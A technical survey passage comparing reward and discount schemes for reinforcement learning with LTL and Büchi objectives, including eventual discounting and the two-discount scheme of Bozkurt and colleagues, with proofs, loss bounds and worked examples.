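Hahn and colleagues proposed a scheme that gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition while the coin still ends the episode. They also proposed one without the coin and the sink, which leaves the plain product MDP with a discount that applies only at accepting transitions. Both schemes appear in their preprint of January 2020 and, with a full proof, in their paper on faithful and effective schemes later that year. In 2023 Voloshin and colleagues arrived at the same quantity under the name "eventual discounting" and bounded how much satisfaction probability a learner can lose by maximising it.

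### Paying at every accepting transition

With the coin still in place, the expected total reward is $\mathbb{E}^\pi[M]$, where $M$ counts the accepting transitions up to the end of the episode. It equals the probability of reaching the sink divided by $1-\zeta$, so it lies between 0 and $1/(1-\zeta)$, and it reaches the upper limit exactly when the policy satisfies the Büchi condition with probability 1. Below the threshold, this scheme gives the wrong policies the highest value in the same cases as the sink reward. For example, at $\zeta = 0.99$ the loop that accepts until it fails has an expected reward of 50.3, while the better action has 50.

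The total reward varies a lot between episodes, even under a policy that is certain to succeed. Under such a policy, an episode ends at the first unlucky coin toss, so $M$ has a geometric distribution with mean $1/(1-\zeta)$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\zeta}/(1-\zeta)$. At $\zeta = 0.99$ the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 99.5. Two episodes can easily bring rewards of 10 and 250, so the learner has to average over many to estimate the policy's mean reward of 100. Hahn and colleagues name this variability as the weakness of the total reward.

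### Replacing the coin with a discount

The variability comes entirely from the coin, whose bias the designer knows. So the interpreter can replace each coin toss by its average effect. An accepting transition that comes after $i$ others earns its reward only if the coin has let the episode continue $i$ times, which has probability $\zeta^i$. Instead of tossing, the interpreter can let the run go on and pay $\zeta^i$. Hahn and colleagues call this a ζ-biased discounted reward. A run of the unaltered product with $N$ accepting transitions then collects

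$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\zeta^i = \frac{1-\zeta^N}{1-\zeta},$$

which is $1/(1-\zeta)$ if $N$ is infinite.

To prove that $D$ and $M$ have the same expectation, they use the fact that the expectation of a whole-number random variable $X \ge 0$ is the sum of $\Pr(X>n)$ over all $n \ge 0$. A run of the augmented MDP takes more than $n$ accepting transitions only if the same run of the product would take more than $n$ and the coin lets it continue $n$ times in a row. Hence $\Pr(M>n) = \zeta^n\Pr(N>n)$. (The preprint gives the chance of continuing $n$ times as $(1-\zeta)^n$, a slip that the later paper corrects.) On the other side, $D$ contains the term $\zeta^n$ exactly when $N > n$. Therefore

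$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[D] = \sum_{n\ge 0}\zeta^n\Pr(N>n) = \sum_{n\ge 0}\Pr(M>n) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[M].$$

Multiplying the expected return by $1-\zeta$ gives $\mathbb{E}^\pi[1-\zeta^N]$, the probability of reaching the sink. All three schemes rank policies identically at every $\zeta$, so the results proved for the sink also hold here, including the existence of a threshold.

The return no longer varies between runs, at least for the perfect policy. At $\zeta = 0.99$ each of its runs collects exactly 100, half of it within the first 69 accepting transitions. Any remaining variation comes from the environment and from any randomness in the policy.

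An interpreter that literally paid $\zeta^i$ would make the reward depend on $i$, which the product state does not record. Hahn and colleagues avoid this by always paying 1 and multiplying everything that comes afterwards by $\zeta$. The expected reward from the start is the same, and the best value $V(x)$ from a product state $x$ now satisfies an equation without any counter:

$$V(x) = \max_a \sum_y T(x,a)(y)\cdot\begin{cases}1+\zeta V(y) & \text{if } (x,a,y)\in\Gamma,\\ V(y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

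The preprint summarizes the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". Steps without an accepting transition are not discounted, however many there are, so the ties between acting now and acting later remain. For a state whose only action is a non-accepting loop, the equation for its value is $V(x) = V(x)$, which any number solves, although the true value is 0. Most reinforcement learning software also assumes one constant discount, so a programmer has to change it to accept a discount that depends on the transition.

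### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues work with accepting states instead of transitions. A run earns 1 at every step at which the automaton is in an accepting state, and the weight of that reward is $\zeta$ raised to the number of earlier visits to such states. (They write $\gamma$ for $\zeta$.) The time between visits doesn't enter. If $N$ counts the visits, the run collects $1 + \zeta + \cdots + \zeta^{N-1}$, so the value of a policy is

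$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[\frac{1-\zeta^N}{1-\zeta}\right],$$

the same expression as before. (Their proof lets the sum run one term too far and then applies a formula for geometric sums that is wrong by one term in the other direction, so the result is correct.)

Counting visits to accepting states instead of accepting transitions can change $N$ slightly. In the automaton for "eventually always $a$", the jump enters the accepting state $q_1$ before the automaton has read any $a$. If the robot jumps in the corridor and leaves the dock as soon as it arrives, the jump counts as a visit, so $N$ rises by one, from 1 or 0 to 2 or 1. At $\zeta = 0.9$, the value of this failing policy, multiplied by $1-\zeta$, rises from 0.08 to 0.172. To translate exactly between the two conventions, a designer can mark every transition that leaves an accepting state as accepting.

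Both groups present their scheme as a simplification of the earlier one by Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses one discount at accepting states and another elsewhere. Hahn and colleagues claim in the preprint that a single parameter is simpler and more intuitive than two that depend on each other. Voloshin and colleagues call their value function new. They say that it drops the technical assumptions of the two-discount work and strengthens its guarantee, because it bounds the loss at each fixed $\zeta$ and not only in the limit. They do not cite the work on the sink construction or the biased discount. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) also contains the idea. It discounts more heavily at the rewarded states so that the frequency of visits stops mattering, and in one step of a proof it sets the discount everywhere else to 1.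 The objective was therefore at least three years old in 2023. Voloshin and colleagues added a theorem about the loss, stated for any class of policies, and a method for using the scheme with neural networks and continuous actions.

### How much probability the learner can lose

The theorem uses the expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, $O^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi[N \mid N<\infty]$, which one can take to be 0 for a policy that never fails. Let $m$ be the supremum of $O^\pi$ over all policies in the class, $a^*$ the supremum of their satisfaction probabilities, and $\pi_\zeta$ a policy with the highest value at $\zeta$. Then

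$$a^* - a^{\pi_\zeta} \le 2m\log(1/\zeta),$$

where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof begins with a single policy. Its value, multiplied by $1-\zeta$, exceeds its satisfaction probability by the contribution of the failing runs. For a failing run with $n$ visits this is $1-\zeta^n = 1-e^{-n\log(1/\zeta)}$, and since $1-e^{-x} \le x$, it is at most $n\log(1/\zeta)$. A fraction $1-a^\pi$ of the runs fail, with $O^\pi$ visits on average. Hence

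$$0 \le (1-\zeta)V^\pi - a^\pi \le (1-a^\pi)\,O^\pi\log(1/\zeta) \le O^\pi\log(1/\zeta).$$

Voloshin and colleagues get the same result from the convexity of the moment generating function of $N$. To compare a policy $\pi$ with $\pi_\zeta$, they then write

$$a^\pi - a^{\pi_\zeta} = \big[a^\pi - (1-\zeta)V^\pi\big] + (1-\zeta)\big[V^\pi - V^{\pi_\zeta}\big] + \big[(1-\zeta)V^{\pi_\zeta} - a^{\pi_\zeta}\big].$$

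The middle bracket is not positive, because $\pi_\zeta$ has the highest value. The proof bounds each of the outer two brackets by $m\log(1/\zeta)$, which gives the factor 2. The last step lets $\pi$ run through policies whose satisfaction probabilities approach $a^*$.

The factor 2 is unnecessary. The value never underestimates the satisfaction probability, so the bracket for $\pi$ is also not positive, and only the error of the policy the learner ends up with can cause a loss. Their proof contains the inequality that shows this, but they state the lemma with an absolute value, which hides the sign.

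The logarithm can go as well. The earlier estimate $1-\zeta^n \le n(1-\zeta)$ is slightly tighter, since $1-\zeta$ is always below $\log(1/\zeta)$, though near one the two are almost equal (0.01 and 0.01005 at $\zeta = 0.99$). Together these changes give

$$a^* - a^{\pi_\zeta} \le (1-\zeta)\,(1-a^{\pi_\zeta})\,O^{\pi_\zeta}.$$

The product $(1-a^\pi)O^\pi$ is the expected number of accepting transitions on failing runs, with successful runs counted as zero. It can't exceed $f^\pi$, the expected number of transient accepting visits over all runs, so this bound is at least as good as the one for the sink construction. The published bound, which uses $O^\pi$ alone, can be better or worse than $(1-\zeta)f^\pi$. It is worse for a policy that goes directly to an accepting class with probability 0.99, and otherwise takes 100 accepting transitions and then falls into a trap. This policy has $f^\pi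 = 1$ but $O^\pi = 100$, because $O^\pi$ isn't weighted by the probability of failure. The published bound is better for a policy that takes 100 transient accepting transitions and then always succeeds, since $f^\pi = 100$ and there are no failing runs.

Another version of the bound never exceeds 1. Since $\zeta^x$ is convex in $x$, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of $\zeta^N$ over failing runs is at least $\zeta^{O^\pi}$, so the loss is at most $1-\zeta^m$. The table compares these bounds for the example where the loop fails with probability 0.01 per step and the alternative succeeds with probability 1/2. Failing runs in the loop take 100 accepting transitions on average, so $m = 100$.

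| $\zeta$ | Actual loss | $1-\zeta^m$ | $(1-\zeta)m$ | $2m\log(1/\zeta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 10 | 21.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.634 | 1 | 2.01 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.5 | 1.003 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.200 |

If the learner picks one of the two actions outright, its loss here is either 0 or 0.5, so a bound below 0.5 proves that it picked the right one. The published bound falls below 0.5 at $\zeta = 0.9975$, the bound without the factor 2 and the logarithm at 0.995, and the bound from Jensen's inequality at 0.9931. The learner actually switches to the right action at 0.9901.

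The same example clarifies the claim by Voloshin and colleagues that suboptimality shrinks at the rate $\log(1/\zeta)$. In a finite MDP with positional policies, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks at this rate, but the loss itself drops to exactly zero at some threshold below one. Below that threshold, the loss need not shrink at all. Voloshin and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they claim in the introduction, without mentioning $\zeta$, that the optimal policy under eventual discounting maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

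### When there are infinitely many policies

In a finite MDP it is enough to consider the finitely many positional policies, so $m$ is finite. With continuous states or actions, $m$ can be infinite, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Voloshin and colleagues explain that the class then contains policies that fail only after visiting accepting states arbitrarily many times. If the task is to cycle between two zones while avoiding a third, one policy might complete the cycle a million times before it enters the forbidden zone, and another a billion times.

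The scheme itself can fail in this situation, as a small constructed example shows. A learner chooses between a safe action, which accepts forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to a trap, and a machine with a speed dial. At speed $s$, between 0 and 1/2, the machine finishes a job at each step with probability $s$, which is an accepting transition, and breaks down for good with probability $s^2$. At low speed it finishes more jobs before it breaks, $1/s$ on average, but at any fixed positive speed it breaks eventually, and at speed 0 it never finishes anything. So every fixed speed satisfies the objective with probability 0. The value of speed $s > 0$, multiplied by $1-\zeta$, is

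$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+s},$$

and this exceeds 1/2 whenever $s < 1-\zeta$. A designer who raises $\zeta$ from 0.99 to 0.999 only causes the learner to turn the dial down further. At every $\zeta$ below one, some speed is worth more than the safe action, and the learner gives up a success probability of 1/2 for nothing. (A policy that halved the speed after each job would succeed with positive probability, but it would have to count the jobs, and the policies considered here depend only on the current state of the product.)

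Voloshin and colleagues suggest that a compact policy class and continuous transition probabilities may be enough to restore the guarantee, but leave the conditions to future work. In the machine example, the dial settings form a closed interval and the probabilities vary continuously with the setting, so some further condition is needed.

Their other reply is that computers work with finite precision. A computer can represent only finitely many policies, so the supremum is a maximum over a finite set. Strictly, each $O^\pi$ must also be finite, which finitely many policies alone do not ensure. If a single policy faces an environment that first draws a number $k$ with probability proportional to $1/k^2$ and then allows $k$ accepting visits before the trap, its expected number of visits is infinite. Finite precision makes the set of states finite too, which rules this out. (Even in that case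 the error of the policy still tends to zero as $\zeta$ tends to one, only more slowly than in proportion to $1-\zeta$. As Voloshin and colleagues remark, the argument really needs a condition on the average of $\zeta^N$ over failing runs, and a finite $O^\pi$ is just easier to interpret.)

The reply is correct as a statement of existence, but it gives a designer little practical guidance. If the dial moves in steps of one millionth, then $m$ is a million, and the learner prefers the safe action only when $1-\zeta$ is below one millionth. A finer dial moves the threshold for $\zeta$ closer to one without making the task harder for the machine.

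A better defence may be Voloshin and colleagues' observation that when eventual discounting fails, it selects a policy that is hard to tell from a successful one. The slow machine finishes a very large number of jobs. Whether that is good enough depends on what the designer meant by "forever". If the designer meant "for a very long time", the slow machine may well be preferable to a gamble that does nothing half the time. Voloshin and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement to good behaviour over a long but finite time. They suspect that in general the difficulty is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment. For some stability tasks in control engineering, for example, a policy can be certified to satisfy the formula using a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that decreases along every path of the system.

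### Later work that adopts it

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, use eventual discounting as a constraint. To find the policy with the most ordinary reward among those that best satisfy the formula, they maximise $R^\pi + \lambda V^\pi$, where $R^\pi$ is the discounted ordinary reward and $V^\pi$ is the value under eventual discounting. If the best $V^\pi$ exceeds the next best by more than $\epsilon$, and ordinary rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ with discount $\gamma$, then any $\lambda$ above $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ ensures that the maximising policy has the best $V^\pi$. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a gap of 0.1, $\lambda$ must exceed 1000 to meet this condition. A finite policy class always has such a gap, and so do some infinite classes, such as one policy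 that always reaches the target plus infinitely many that stay far away from it. If policies come arbitrarily close to the best value without attaining it, there is no gap, and increasing $\lambda$ keeps improving $V^\pi$ while reducing the ordinary reward. Since the gap is usually unknown, Shah and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by experiment.

They also reward partial progress through the automaton, and prove that this changes little. They assume there is a constant $M$ such that no failing run visits an accepting state after step $M$. Such a run makes at most $M+1$ visits, and the value of any policy, multiplied by $1-\zeta$, is within $\epsilon$ of its satisfaction probability if $\zeta \ge (1-\epsilon)^{1/(M+1)}$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, this means $\zeta \ge 0.9999$. As stated in words, the assumption covers every failing run, and even the simple loop violates it because its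 failing runs can be of any length. Their formula for the assumption restricts only an average over failing runs, which is enough because $\zeta^x$ is convex.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train one policy to follow many formulas, including ones not seen in training, and extend the bound to this setting. If the formula is drawn at random, the average loss is again at most $2\log(1/\zeta)$ times the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, now averaged over formulas as well. This is a small extension, because drawing a formula is just one more random step at the start of the run. But with infinitely many possible formulas, the class of policies is infinite even if the environment is finite, and nothing ensures that the supremum over policies is finite. *DeepLTL* also counts the first accepting visit as $\zeta$, where Voloshin and colleagues count it as 1.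 This multiplies every value by $\zeta$ and leaves the best policy unchanged, but the lemma about single policies no longer holds. A policy that is certain to succeed has no failing runs, so the lemma would allow no error, but its value multiplied by $1-\zeta$ is $\zeta$ instead of 1.

Jackermeier and Abate do not use eventual discounting in their method because it does not reward speed. For the formula "eventually $a$", it gives the same return to a policy that reaches $a$ in ten steps and to one that takes ten thousand. They train with an ordinary discount on every step, and accept that the resulting policy may have a somewhat lower satisfaction probability. Their appendix illustrates this with the earlier choice between the certain action $A$ and the gamble $B$. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the learner takes the gamble at any ordinary discount above about 0.01. For users who care mainly about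 satisfaction, they describe how to add eventual discounting by giving the policy network information about which automaton transitions lead to accepting states, but they leave experiments with it to future work.

Two works from February 2026 differ in a similar way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lets both the reward and the discount vary over the product. It proves that, for some cap on the rewards and some discount factor, the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest probability of meeting the Büchi condition. Like the threshold for the sink, this existence result does not quantify the loss at a given discount. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* writes the usual multi-task objective with an ordinary discount on every step. It notes that removing the resulting bias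 requires a slightly more sophisticated objective, and cites Hahn, Bozkurt and Voloshin together for this.

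## Separate discount factors for accepting and other states

Eventual discounting leaves the steps between accepting visits undiscounted, so postponing success doesn't reduce the learner's return. In 2019, before either version of that scheme appeared, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed discounting these steps too, but much more lightly than the accepting ones. They wanted a discount factor below one in every state because the standard convergence proof for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, relies on it. Their method adds a second parameter and a new kind of error, which affects policies that succeed slowly.

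### The scheme and its ratio condition

The scheme works on the product MDP and uses accepting states instead of accepting transitions. Write $R(s)$ for the reward and $\Gamma(s)$ for the discount at state $s$. At an accepting state, the learner earns $1-\gamma_B$, and the discount $\gamma_B$ applies to everything that comes afterwards. At any other state it earns nothing, and the discount is $\gamma$. Both discounts lie strictly between 0 and 1. The return of a run $s_0,s_1,\ldots$ is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of all earlier states:

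$$G=\sum_{i\ge 0}R(s_i)\prod_{j<i}\Gamma(s_j).$$

If $T_i$ is the number of non-accepting states that the run passes through before its accepting visit number $i+1$, and $N$ is its total number of accepting visits, then

$$G=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(1-\gamma_B)\,\gamma_B^{\,i}\,\gamma^{T_i}.$$

A run that visits an accepting state at every step has $T_i=0$ for every $i$, so its return is exactly 1. Time spent in other states lowers the return through the factors $\gamma^{T_i}$.

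Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every positional policy tends to its satisfaction probability as $\gamma$ tends to 1, provided that $\gamma_B$ changes with $\gamma$ in such a way that

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\longrightarrow 0.$$

One admissible choice is $1-\gamma_B=\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, which makes the ratio $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ equal to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.9999$, this gives $\gamma_B=0.99$. Setting $1-\gamma_B$ to any fixed power of $1-\gamma$ with an exponent strictly between 0 and 1 also works. The paper's experiments on two grid worlds use $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, which correspond to an exponent of 2/5.

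The printed condition omits the requirement that $\gamma_B$ also tend to 1, which the proof uses. A constant $\gamma_B=0.5$ satisfies the printed condition, but then a failing run that visits an accepting state only once, at the start, has a return of 0.5 however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

### Discounts as chances of stopping

We can interpret each discount as the probability that the run continues. At each accepting state the run ends with a win with probability $1-\gamma_B$, and at every other state it ends with a loss with probability $1-\gamma$. The probability that a run continues past its first $i$ states and then wins at $s_i$ is the product of the earlier discounts times $R(s_i)$, which is one term of the return. The sum of these terms is the probability of winning, so the value of a policy is its probability of winning.

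The sink construction also ends runs with a win, and it errs only when a run that would have failed ends with a win before settling. With separate discount factors, a run that would have succeeded can also end too early with a loss, so the value may lie above or below the satisfaction probability.

The ratio condition controls the premature losses. In an accepting recurrent class where a run takes $n$ ordinary steps on average for each accepting visit, it faces $n$ chances of a loss, each of size $1-\gamma$, for every chance of a win of size $1-\gamma_B$. If both discounts tend to 1 while the ratio $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ tends to some constant $c$, the probability of a win in this class tends to

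$$\frac{1}{1+cn}.$$

The correct value is 1, so $c$ has to be zero. A small positive $c$ would be enough if $n$ were small, but $n$ depends on the environment and the policy, and the designer does not know it. In the earlier example, the learner chooses between the certain action $A$, which accepts on every second step, and the gamble $B$, which with probability 0.6 accepts at every step and otherwise never accepts. Action $A$ has $n = 1$, so its value tends to $1/(1+c)$, and a learner with discounts close to 1 chooses the gamble whenever $c$ is above 2/3.

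Two special cases connect the scheme with the earlier ones. If $\gamma=\gamma_B$, the return is $1-\gamma$ times the ordinary discounted count of accepting visits. The ratio is always 1, and the value in a recurrent class tends to $1/(1+n)$, the frequency of accepting visits, which is the error that results from using an ordinary discount. If $\gamma=1$, no run can end with a loss. With $\zeta=\gamma_B$, the return is $1-\zeta^N$ and the value is $\mathbb{E}[1-\zeta^N]$, the same as for the sink. The scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues keeps $\gamma$ strictly between $\gamma_B$ and 1, and the ratio condition moves the scheme towards the second case.

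### From bounds on the return to a threshold

The proof rests on a chain of inequalities for the return $G_t$ from step $t$ onwards:

$$0\le\gamma G_{t+1}\le G_t\le 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B G_{t+1}\le 1.$$

If the state at step $t$ is accepting, $G_t$ equals the expression to its right, and otherwise it equals $\gamma G_{t+1}$. For any given value of $G_{t+1}$, $G_t$ is therefore largest when the state is accepting and smallest when it is not. Treating every state in a stretch of the run as non-accepting thus gives a lower bound on the return, and treating every state there as accepting gives an upper bound.

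Take first an accepting state $s$ in a recurrent class of a policy $\pi$. The run returns to $s$ with probability 1. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps this takes, and treat the $\tau-1$ states in between as ordinary. Then the value $v$ of $s$ satisfies

$$v\ge 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau-1}]\,v.$$

Because $\gamma^x$ is convex in $x$, Jensen's inequality allows the average over $\tau$ to move into the exponent, so $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau-1}]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]-1}$. Let $n$ be any number that is at least 1 and at least $\mathbb{E}[\tau]-1$. In a finite chain the expected return time is finite, so such an $n$ exists. Solving for $v$ and using $\gamma^n\ge 1-n(1-\gamma)$, which holds for $n\ge 1$, gives

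$$v\ge\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n}\ge\frac{1}{1+n\dfrac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}-n(1-\gamma)}.$$

The last term of the denominator vanishes as $\gamma$ tends to 1, and the middle term vanishes because of the ratio condition. The value of $s$ therefore tends to 1.

A run that starts elsewhere may need time to reach such a state. If successful runs need $m$ steps on average, then by the same convexity argument the delay multiplies the return by at least $\gamma^m$. This factor tends to 1 as $\gamma$ does, whether or not the ratio condition holds. At $\gamma=0.99999$, a delay of 1,000 steps reduces the return by about 1%, and a delay of about 69,000 steps halves it.

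Let $m'$ be the average number of steps that failing runs take before entering a rejecting recurrent class, where they can earn nothing more. Counting all these steps as accepting visits and applying Jensen's inequality again gives an upper bound of $1-\gamma_B^{m'}$ on the average return of failing runs. The bound is loose because only accepting visits earn anything. The expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, which Voloshin and colleagues use, could replace $m'$.

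Let $a^\pi$ be the satisfaction probability of $\pi$, and let $v_{\min}$ be the smallest value among the accepting states in its recurrent classes. Together the bounds say that

$$\gamma^m\,v_{\min}\,a^\pi\;\le\;V^\pi\;\le\;a^\pi+(1-a^\pi)\big(1-\gamma_B^{m'}\big),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of the policy, and both sides tend to $a^\pi$.

The threshold exists because there are finitely many positional policies. Let $d$ be the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two positional policies from the same state. Once every policy's value is within $d/2$ of its satisfaction probability, a worse policy cannot have a higher value than a better one. The proof for the sink could allow an error as large as $d$ because the best policy is never undervalued there. Here the better policy can be undervalued while the worse one is overvalued, so each error can be at most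 $d/2$.

Bozkurt and colleagues define the threshold $\gamma'$ as a discount at which all errors are below $d/2$. Strictly, the definition should also require the errors to stay below $d/2$ for every larger $\gamma$, because a policy's error may not shrink steadily as $\gamma$ increases. A premature win and a premature loss can cancel at one discount but not at a larger one. Such a $\gamma'$ still exists because the values converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and there are finitely many policies.

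### A certain success that comes too slowly

Suppose a policy is certain to visit an accepting state once every $k$ steps. Counted from the first visit, its value is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^{k-1}}.$$

The table gives this value for the discounts in the paper's experiments and for a $\gamma$ ten times closer to 1.

| Steps per accepting visit, $k$ | $\gamma_B=0.99$, $\gamma=0.99999$ | $\gamma_B=0.99$, $\gamma=0.999999$ | Sink, any $\zeta$ |
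|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.910 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.504 | 1 |

A patrol of 1,000 steps never fails, but with the paper's discounts it wins only about half the time. Suppose the learner can choose between this patrol and a gamble that, with probability 0.6, accepts at every step and otherwise leads to a trap. The gamble has value 0.6, because its successful runs have no ordinary steps in which to lose. The learner therefore takes the gamble and gives up certain success. It would choose correctly only for patrols of up to 676 steps.

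In theory, the sink removes the need for a threshold when some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't hold with separate discount factors, because such a policy no longer has value 1. A policy that can fail the objective may therefore have the highest value.

In this example with $n=999$, the proof gives a lower bound of 0.503, close to the actual value of 0.504. The return time is constant, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality. If the patrol length varied around the same average, the value would be somewhat higher, because short rounds would raise it more than long rounds would lower it.

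A designer can favour the patrol by lowering $\gamma_B$, which makes wins more likely relative to losses. At $\gamma=0.99999$, the patrol is worth more than the gamble for any $\gamma_B$ below about 0.9853. But lowering $\gamma_B$ also lets failing runs win more often. The earlier loop that accepts until it fails contains no ordinary steps, so its threshold is the same as for the sink. The learner avoids the loop only if $\gamma_B$ is above about 0.9901, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

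If an environment contains both choices, no $\gamma_B$ gives the correct preference in both at $\gamma=0.99999$, so the designer has to raise $\gamma$. With $\gamma_B=0.995$ and $\gamma=0.999999$, the patrol is worth 0.834 and the gamble 0.6, while the failing loop is worth 0.334 and its alternative 0.5. The square-root choice, which ties $\gamma$ to $\gamma_B$, can also give both correct preferences, but the learner prefers the patrol only once $\gamma_B$ exceeds about 0.9993, where $\gamma$ is about 0.9999996.

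### Which parameter comes first

Hahn and colleagues object that the scheme entangles two parameters. In their account, one makes the reward faithful, and the other provides contraction, meaning that repeated updates pull the learner's estimates towards a single solution. They recover the two-discount scheme by giving their ζ-biased discount to a learner that also discounts every step by $\gamma$. The combined discount is $\gamma_B=\zeta\gamma$ at accepting transitions and $\gamma$ elsewhere. The paper's values of $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$ correspond to a $\zeta$ of about 0.99001.

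They add that $\gamma$ is really a function of $\gamma_B$, not the reverse. This changes little algebraically, since $1-\gamma_B=\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and $1-\gamma=(1-\gamma_B)^2$ describe the same curve, but it suggests a better order for choosing the parameters. If the designer first fixes $\gamma_B$ above the threshold for the sink and then raises $\gamma$ alone, every value tends to $\mathbb{E}[1-\gamma_B^N]$. At that limit each suboptimal policy is strictly worse than the best one, so the learner still chooses correctly for $\gamma$ close enough to 1. No ratio condition is necessary, because the ratio tends to zero when $\gamma_B$ stays fixed.

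Taking the limits in the opposite order fails. If the designer fixes $\gamma$ and raises $\gamma_B$ towards 1, wins become rarer while losses stay as likely as before. The value of any cycle that contains an ordinary step then tends to zero, so only policies that eventually accept at every step keep a positive value. When both discounts are raised together, the ratio condition prevents this.

The slow patrol is still a problem despite this objection. Once a learner discounts each step by $\gamma$, the ζ-biased scheme has the same values as the two-discount scheme, apart from the small difference between $\zeta$ and $\gamma_B$. Hahn and colleagues treat the two as one method in their experiments and train with $\gamma=0.99999$ throughout. For the theory, they rely on a general result that a policy which stays optimal for all discounts close enough to 1 also maximises the undiscounted total.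 This again requires $\gamma$ to be above an unknown threshold. The theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues has an advantage here because it concerns the discounted reward that the learner actually maximises.

The second discount also breaks ties. Without a discount on time, jumping at once and jumping later were equally good for the robot at the dock. Now jumping is worth $\gamma$ and staying for one more step is worth $\gamma^2$, so the learner should jump, and a policy that always picks the action with the highest value no longer waits forever. At $\gamma=0.99999$, however, the two values differ by only one part in 100,000, so the learner has to estimate them accurately enough to rank them correctly.

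Several later works allow $\gamma=1$ and so lose this benefit. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the Bellman equation can then have many solutions. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) studies repeated updates in the same setting.

### Keeping track of several accepting sets

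Xuan and colleagues list *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) among the works that use the two-discount reward and allow $\gamma=1$. The paper starts from a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets and requires a run to visit each of them infinitely often. This condition suits a robot that must keep returning to both room $a$ and room $b$.

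A policy that depends only on the environment state and the automaton state may not be able to meet this condition. In a corridor between the two rooms, the robot must sometimes turn left and sometimes right, and the product state may not show which room it should visit next. Cai and colleagues therefore add a record $T$ of the accepting sets that the robot still has to visit. Visiting a set removes it from $T$. When $T$ becomes empty, it is reset to all the sets except the one just visited. The product state becomes $(s,q,T)$, and the robot can head for room $a$ whenever the set for $a$ is still in $T$.

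This turns the several requirements back into one. A run visits every accepting set infinitely often exactly when it keeps removing sets from $T$, because it cannot finish a round without visiting all of them. Storing $T$ takes memory, since $k$ accepting sets have $2^k$ subsets, so three sets can multiply the number of product states by eight. The construction also marks the end of each round, and Cai and colleagues use these marks to design a potential function, an extra signal that guides the learner between accepting visits.

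### Rewards that grow with the number of visits

Another extension varies the reward for accepting visits. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, add a counter to the product that records the number of accepting visits, up to a maximum $K$. When the counter is $n$, the next accepting visit gives a reward $R_n$ between 0 and a cap $U$, with discount $1-R_n$. All other steps have reward 0 and discount $\gamma$. With $K=0$, the reward is constant and the scheme is the same as Bozkurt and colleagues' with $\gamma_B=1-U$.

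In terms of stopping, $R_n$ is the chance that the visit ends the run with a win. The first few visits are weak evidence that visits will continue forever, so it makes sense to give them a smaller chance. In their experiments, Shao and Kwiatkowska let the reward grow linearly, with $R_n=Un/K$. Their definition requires positive rewards, but this formula gives the first visit a reward of zero, so the learner treats that visit as an ordinary step. With $U=0.1$ and $K=10$, a failing run that makes ten accepting visits in a row wins with probability at most 0.372. With a constant reward of 0.1, it would win with probability 0.651.

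The motivating example is a grid with two routes. The first passes through easily reached accepting states into a dead end. The second leads through a random gate, after which the robot may reach a place where it can keep visiting accepting states forever. A learner with constant rewards finds the first route early and may stay with it for a long time. The growing rewards make that route less attractive from the start.

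Shao and Kwiatkowska also offer a rule for choosing the parameters. Let $C_\varnothing$ be the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a rejecting class, $C_F$ the expected number of ordinary states before it enters an accepting one, and $N_F$ the expected number of steps between accepting visits there. They recommend

$$U=\frac{1}{C_\varnothing},\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{1}{C_\varnothing N_F+C_F},$$

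and say that this generally suffices if the best policy beats the next best by about 0.5 in satisfaction probability. For their gate example, where $C_\varnothing$ and $C_F$ are about 10 and $N_F$ is 1, the rule gives $U=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$.

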